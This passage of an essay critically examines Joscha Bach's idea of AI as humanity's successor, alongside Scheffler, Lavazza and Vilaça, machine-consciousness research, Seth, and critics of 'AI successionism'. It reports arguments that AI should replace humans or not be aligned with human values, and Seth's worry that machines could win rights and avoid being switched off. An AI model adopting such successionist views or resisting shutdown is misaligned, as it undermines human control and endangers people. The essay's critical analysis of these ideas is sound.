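Another of his examples fits succession better. He said the Dalai Lama identifies as a form of government rather than as a particular man. When one Dalai Lama dies, his advisers choose another suitable person and teach him who he is, and he learns about his past lives from the journals he supposedly wrote in them. An AI might take up a human tradition in a similar way. But the advisers choose the new Dalai Lama, and he accepts the role. Bach expects a fully freed mind to reject anything people have taught it that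 it finds false or limiting, which could easily include such a role.

### The loss Bach concedes

Late in the interview, Trazzi passed on a listener's question about the probability of doom. Bach put the probability at one in the physical universe, given enough time. He gave no figure for the next hundred years and was not sure the timescale made a difference. Even in the best case, he said, people would gradually evolve into "something that we don't care about anymore". These descendants would be unrecognisable and want nothing that people want now, and their aesthetics would be "just too alien". He did not call this bad, because he thinks evolution works that way.

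This is a large concession, because it is hard to take comfort in mind children one would not care about. Bach might reply that care can pass down a chain even if the first generation would feel nothing for the last. Suppose each generation keeps 90% of what the previous one valued. Each then hands the world to successors who share most of its values, but only about 35% of the original values remain after ten generations, and about half a percent after fifty.

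A rapid transition to AI could bring as much change as evolution, but all at once, while people who valued the old world were still alive to see it disappear. Bach's comparison with evolution therefore gives people a reason to want a slow transition. Bach did not draw this conclusion, and told Trazzi that AI research was not moving fast enough.

### "You die, Joscha"

Trazzi also asked Bach whether he would agree to his wife and children dying if a thousand AGIs came into being that experienced the world far more richly than they had. Bach replied with the story of the early microbe and photosynthesis, and never said yes or no. The story may help someone compare forms of life across billions of years, but it does not settle whether a father should give up his children.

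Bach was more direct when Trazzi asked whether he would kill himself to let one conscious AI live. "It depends on the AI," he said. He would die for some people, and he could imagine dying for an artificial mind "if they're interesting enough and if there's a point". People do sometimes die for what they value, and his answer does not commit him to sacrificing anyone else. When Trazzi asked how he played the longest game from day to day, Bach said he mostly tried to survive until his kids were out of the house.

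In the MLST debate, Leahy gave Bach a warning that ended "you die, Joscha, you die". When Trazzi read it back to him, Bach answered that he expected to die within about thirty years anyway. He added that Trazzi might have a little longer but was also certain to die as things stood, whereas with AGI he might or might not.

This is a reasonable answer if only one man's prospects are at stake, since someone who is sure to die might gamble on a technology that could end ageing. But Leahy had also been talking about his mother and his friends, and a threat to everyone is different from a threat to Bach alone. Trazzi had objected earlier that every human dying is a strange reason not to care about all humans. Bach denied that he was arguing this. He said that people are a kind of consciousness that happens to run on human brains and could run on something else.

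In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures later included in his book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains why the difference matters so much. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Few people would be indifferent to this just because they would already be dead, and much of what they were doing would lose its point. Cancer researchers, for example, are happy to work towards a cure that may come after their deaths, but they would have little reason to continue if there would soon be no patients.

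Since the asteroid would also kill everyone's loved ones, Scheffler adds a case in which nobody dies early. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, no child has been born for more than twenty-five years, and the last generation is growing old. Scheffler finds it plausible that people in such a world would sink into apathy and despair. Yet everyone alive today will also be dead before very long, and we don't treat that as a crisis. He concludes that, in some respects, the future existence of people we do not know matters more to us than our own survival.

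His evidence is imagined reactions and a novel, and he does not claim that everybody shares these attitudes. He finds it hard to believe that people who had always known they were the last generation would mind less. If he is even roughly right, Bach's remark that he himself will die anyway does not answer a warning about the end of humanity.

But Scheffler's argument could also support Bach's view. If people need someone to come after them more than they need to survive themselves, perhaps machines could be those successors. Scheffler was thinking of human successors, and whether AI could take their place seems to depend on the activity. Machines could carry on a mathematician's work, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer. People who keep up a tradition hope that their successors will share its values. Scheffler compares a future that still holds people one cares about to a party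 one has to leave before the end. The descendants Bach describes, with their alien tastes, would be strangers, though an AI that had grown up with human traditions and cared about them might not be.

### An heir for the last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça come closer to Bach's subject because they argue for building artificial successors. They do not discuss his views, and Parfit and Scheffler were not answering him either. Lavazza and Vilaça start from the premise that humans have intrinsic value and that people should try to prevent human extinction. They would turn to artificial heirs only if something like climate change or incurable viruses made extinction likely.

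Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to replace her dying daughter. Humanoid robots would study particular people and reproduce their memories, character, voice and affections. Other robots would not be modeled on any one person, but would be given knowledge of the human world and traits such as an aversion to harming others. Lavazza and Vilaça therefore try to preserve the psychological links that Parfit cared about, while Bach expects those links to fade.

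They think these robots would probably not be conscious as humans are, and would then preserve only part of the value of a human world. That is better than nothing if people are going to die out anyway, and the robots might restart sentient life from chemicals. But preserving part of the value is a poor reason to replace people who could have lived. If the robots would preserve a third of it, replacing humanity in advance would make sense only if humanity had less than a one-in-three chance of surviving. Keeping the robots in reserve avoids the risk of replacing people who would have survived. Bach, who fears that technological civilisation may not last many more decades, could say that the emergency has already begun, but people could still build a reserve while they tried to save themselves.

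Lavazza and Vilaça also consider a superintelligence that destroys humanity. They suggest that it might count as a "super-successor", since humans would have created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants. But they admit that nobody can know whether it would be the heir people wanted.

Even with a planned successor, somebody would have to choose whom to copy, because there could not be billions of these robots. The rich might buy places, and a government might exclude criminals or favour the young. Lavazza and Vilaça would leave the selection to a machine-learning algorithm, which they hope would be less biased than human experts. People would still choose its training data, and their values would shape the result, but the two suggest that the public could first decide democratically whether to trust the algorithm. Bach proposed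 no comparable way for people to agree to their mind children.

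## Conscious AI, the "worthy successor" and its critics (2024 to 2026)

Lavazza and Vilaça would accept robot successors that were probably not conscious, but Bach would not. On Manifold in 2024, Steve Hsu asked him why a successor intelligence should be conscious. Bach answered that its makers would have failed unless it "has the ability to become self aware in real time".

Bach requires a successor to be conscious, partly because he thinks a universe without experience would be boring. He also hopes that a conscious machine, unlike the "golems" he feared in 2023, could love people. But it could still treat them badly. Cats, which he considers conscious, play with mice before killing them, so consciousness cannot be his only requirement.

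Bach does not expect AI to become conscious automatically as it becomes more capable. He told Jim Rutt in *EP 334 Worldviews* that intelligence varies more or less independently of consciousness, and gave the example of a Waymo self-driving taxi, which he considers highly intelligent but not conscious. He also conjectured that consciousness is almost all or nothing, like pregnancy, and that it starts up like a combustion engine, stuttering at first and then running steadily. If so, people could be completely wrong about whether their successor had any experience.

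### An institute to test the idea

Bach founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC) to study the question outside the AI companies. He told Hsu that some people at OpenAI and Google wanted to work on it, but that their employers had political and business reasons to avoid it. Hsu agreed that a manager trying to raise ten billion dollars would not welcome the answers.

The institute's central claim is the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis. According to Deep Tech Week's *California Institute for Machine Consciousness*, it holds that a general-purpose computer with enough resources can be conscious if it organises itself to perceive its own perceiving and this makes its picture of the world more coherent. CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* proposes to define such a process formally, build it and test it, because behaviour alone is poor evidence of consciousness.

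Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee, in *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, compare the institute's account with their own theory and divide it into three principles:

- **Genesis:** consciousness appears early, as a way of learning, and complex intelligence depends on it.
- **Coherence:** consciousness finds contradictions among a mind's representations and directs attention to them.
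- **Second-order perception:** the system perceives that it is perceiving, at the same moment as it perceives.

The genesis principle is hard to reconcile with current AI. Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach presents "Machine Consciousness and Beyond"*, a summary of his talk at a 2025 summit, reports his view that language models only simulate experience, using human texts. Yet these models do work that until recently seemed to need a human mind. Bach could reply that the principle applies to minds that have to organise themselves from scratch, as a baby's does, and not to programs trained on what such minds have written. But in that case engineers could build very capable machines that never become conscious, which are the successors he does not want.

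In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025), one of the institute's researchers, describes a planned experiment. It starts with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each change according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Even simple rules can produce patterns that nobody can predict without running every step, although some regularities last long enough to learn. Fitz then adds many small neural networks. Each sees only part of this world, tries to predict it, and sends its predictions to the others through noisy messages that lose some information. The experiment would test whether the networks, as they reconcile their partial views, develop a shared model that also represents the group itself. Fitz suspects that consciousness arises from this exchange and that modelling the world is not enough to produce it.

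If such a self-model appeared without anyone programming it, that would support Bach's account of how cells come to act as one person, but it would not show that the group felt anything. Fitz argues that a theory can be valuable for what it explains before it predicts anything new, as Newton's theory of gravity was. This is a fair defence of a young science, but it offers little help in deciding whether machines should become humanity's successors.

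Bach addressed the problem of measurement at a symposium the institute held in Burlingame, California, in April 2026. According to an attendee's notes, *AAAI Symposium on Machine Consciousness*, he proposed an operational definition based on listing what conscious beings express and treating any system that expresses the same things as most likely conscious. Since he also believes that a system could behave exactly like a person and experience nothing, the list would have to include internal mechanisms as well as behaviour. A comment under CIMC's announcement, *AAAI 2026 Spring Symposium*, illustrates the difficulty of relying on behaviour alone. The writer, who signs as "Claude", the name of Anthropic's AI model, says that the question matters to them but that they cannot tell whether this is evidence of anything or simply what a language model would output.

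Bach had suggested another test to Hsu. If a machine could connect to a person so closely that the person experienced it as part of themselves, they would have no more reason to doubt its consciousness than their own. But the experience might still occur entirely in the person's brain, just as a blind man can feel the pavement at the tip of his cane without the cane being conscious.

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) warns that people might create large numbers of conscious systems and cause them to suffer. Bach is less troubled by suffering as such. He told Hsu that the modern "obsession with good and bad experiences is strange", that an experience should be appropriate to the situation, and that it matters more to give a system control over how it feels. A finished mind might have that control, but early prototypes probably would not, and they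 would depend on their makers to notice that something was wrong.

### If consciousness needs life

The institute's work can succeed only if computation can produce consciousness. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. In his earlier book *Being You* (2021), he traced the basic feeling of being a self to the brain's constant work of keeping a body alive. A computer chip has no heartbeat or temperature that it must regulate to survive. If Seth is right, an AI could outthink everyone and take over the planet without being conscious, which is the outcome Bach fears.

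Safron and colleagues count Seth among those who object that simulated water is not wet, an objection similar to Searle's about a simulated rainstorm. They reply that the water could be wet inside its simulation, and that a person in a sufficiently immersive virtual world could feel the wetness. They add that nobody can feel another person's consciousness from outside either, unless enough information passes between the two people.

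Bach's more radical answer is that the human observer is already a simulation, and no less real for that. He gave Rutt the example of money, which began with physical tokens and now runs largely on computers, but still determines who gets what. In the same way, a simulated observer that steered a robot would be a real observer.

This argument works if feeling is like money, where anything that does the job counts as the real thing. Seth could reply that feeling is like digestion, which a computer can model in every detail without breaking down any food. Bach points out that consciousness disappears when the brain is damaged and seems to run at about the speed at which neurons communicate. He uses these facts against panpsychism, the view that all matter is conscious to some degree, and they are some evidence against it. But they don't count against Seth or settle which comparison is right,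 because neurons that communicate are also living cells.

Safron and colleagues sympathise with the institute, but they think that artificial consciousness may need chips with physical feedback loops like those in the brain, and a real or virtual body to act with. They doubt that large language models could be conscious without these.

Anyone considering fully replacing humanity has to allow for this uncertainty. Suppose Bach's theory has an even chance of being right, a conscious successor would be one and a half times as valuable as continued human life, and a successor without consciousness would be worth nothing. Replacing people is then worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 on average, compared with 1 for keeping them. At those odds, replacement makes sense only if a conscious successor would be more than twice as valuable. Bach could object that humanity may not last anyway, which lowers the value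 of keeping people. But he also expects people and machines to live side by side, so people would still be there if the machines turned out not to be conscious. Seth's objection gives Bach a good reason to insist on coexistence, which he has so far mostly just predicted.

Seth also worries about the opposite mistake, that people might give rights to machines that merely seem conscious. They may then be unable to turn the machines off, even when the machines act against human interests. A machine without consciousness could succeed humanity just by persuading enough people that it was a legitimate heir.

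In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), Steve Fleming, who also studies the science of the self, finds flat statements on either side dubious. He can make sense of "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" only as shorthand for moral attitudes. Bach and Seth are both more careful, as Bach calls his view a hypothesis and Seth says "more likely".

### Faggella's worthy successor

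In October 2024 Bach, then AI strategist at Liquid AI, talked with Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, about what a good successor would be like. Faggella uses "worthy successor" for an intelligence beyond humanity that deserves to steer the future. The conversation was the sixth and last episode of a series on the subject on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory. The episode's title, *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, refers to Bach's own standard for a good agent.

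Faggella made his case again in September 2025 at an invitation-only symposium in New York. The journalist Sigal Samuel described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and create kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

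Like Faggella, Bach doesn't think that value depends on belonging to the human species, and he wants consciousness to continue. But Faggella hopes for bliss, whereas Bach told Hsu that whether an emotion is pleasant "doesn't actually matter" and that emotions are tools for getting things done. Bach also expects humans to stay. The image of the torch fits that expectation better than it fits replacement, since one torch can light another without going out.

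At the same symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction because the human spirit would live on in AIs that had learned from human text. This argument fails under Bach's condition, because an AI could preserve the text without the spirit.

The word "worthy" also raises the question of who judges. If people judge a successor by human values, those values still decide the matter, while a successor's approval of itself means little. Bach's answer is the longest game, a standard that belongs to neither side. He returned to the subject with the futurist Anders Sandberg in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg — AI, Consciousness and the Cyborg Leviathan*, a conversation published in March 2026. They discussed whether an AI needs sentience to be motivated to act morally, whether it could and should become more moral than people,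 and why intelligence without wisdom is very dangerous.

Two groups that share a standard could still come into conflict, because each can cooperate perfectly within itself while both want the same land. Even if an AI applied the standard correctly and decided against humans, they would have no obvious reason to accept the decision.

### The case against welcoming a successor

Samuel calls the people at Faggella's symposium "AI successionists". In her account, they regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values. Bach only partly fits this description. He wants safety protocols and hopes that people will survive, but he would align AI with the longest game rather than with human wishes, which is close to what Samuel objects to.

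Successionists talk as if the universe would be better off with superior minds in it. Samuel's main objection is that value is "always value to someone", and that people are valuable to themselves. Bach could accept the principle and point out that a conscious AI would be someone too. Its life would matter to it, and it might find human claims to the planet as parochial as people find those of dinosaurs. This is a good reason to treat such an AI decently, but not for people to disappear for its sake, because their lives would still matter to them.

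Samuel admits that older forms of humanism have no good answer to one of the successionists' points, that humans have always changed and nobody should expect them to look the same in a million years. Bach says much the same about settlers on Mars and edited genes. But people who change gradually can reject a change they dislike. At the symposium, a biologist told Samuel that AI should direct both its own evolution and humanity's, and that only a select group of people would make it through, which would presumably leave everyone else with no say.

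On the podcast The Gray Area, Samuel argued that the movement borrows old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence, and that AI is a dangerous thing to worship. Bach's talk of God is open to this criticism. He could answer that his God is a pattern of cooperation which people can join, and that he does not ask anyone to worship a machine. That distinction would be hard to maintain if a single AI came to play the longest game better than everyone else, as he expects, because people would then have to trust the AI's judgment of what the game required.

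The philosopher Émile Torres, who has attacked such hopes in *Truthdig*, calls the outlook pro-extinctionist and sees in it contempt for people alive now. Bach's remarks about locusts and tapeworms do sound contemptuous. In his defence, he was describing what the species does to the planet, he includes himself in it, and he clearly loves individual people. But any policy based on a low opinion of the species would also affect individuals, including his own children.

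Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected to the risk and accused those who would welcome replacement of "playing dice with humanity's future". He was answering Larry Page and Richard Sutton, not Bach. Page, a co-founder of Google, had accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for opposing a takeover by digital minds. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), holds that people should not resist succession. Bach cannot agree with Sutton in every case, because a golem that nobody can stop would fail Bach's condition and he would have every reason to resist it.

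Bengio's accusation still applies to Bach in one respect. Bach wants a conscious and wise successor, but in 2023 he wanted AI research to go faster when nobody could test a machine for consciousness or wisdom. His institute is trying to develop such a test. Until it succeeds, a faster race makes it more likely that the first machine able to take over will be untested.

Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David A. Price calls people who hold such views "cheerful apocalyptics". Other critics have tried to explain the cheerfulness. They suggest that someone who builds AI and fears that it may destroy humanity can relieve the distress by deciding that the destruction would be a kind of progress. The idea could then spread because it is comforting, whether or not it is true.

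Bach could fairly reply that a comforting belief may still be correct, and that his opponents have an equally strong motive for their view, since people do not like to hear that their species is replaceable. But the critics also warn that people may not get the AI they hope for, and this warning does not depend on anyone's motives. The lucid, loving mind that Bach describes, which keeps people around, is the AI people would get if things went well.

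These beliefs could have practical effects even if few people share them. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised, the guest said very few people have the skill to build frontier AI, so their personal beliefs could decide matters for all of civilisation. She was troubled that prominent voices could not even agree that humans should stay in control, because that makes it hard to advance any safety policy.
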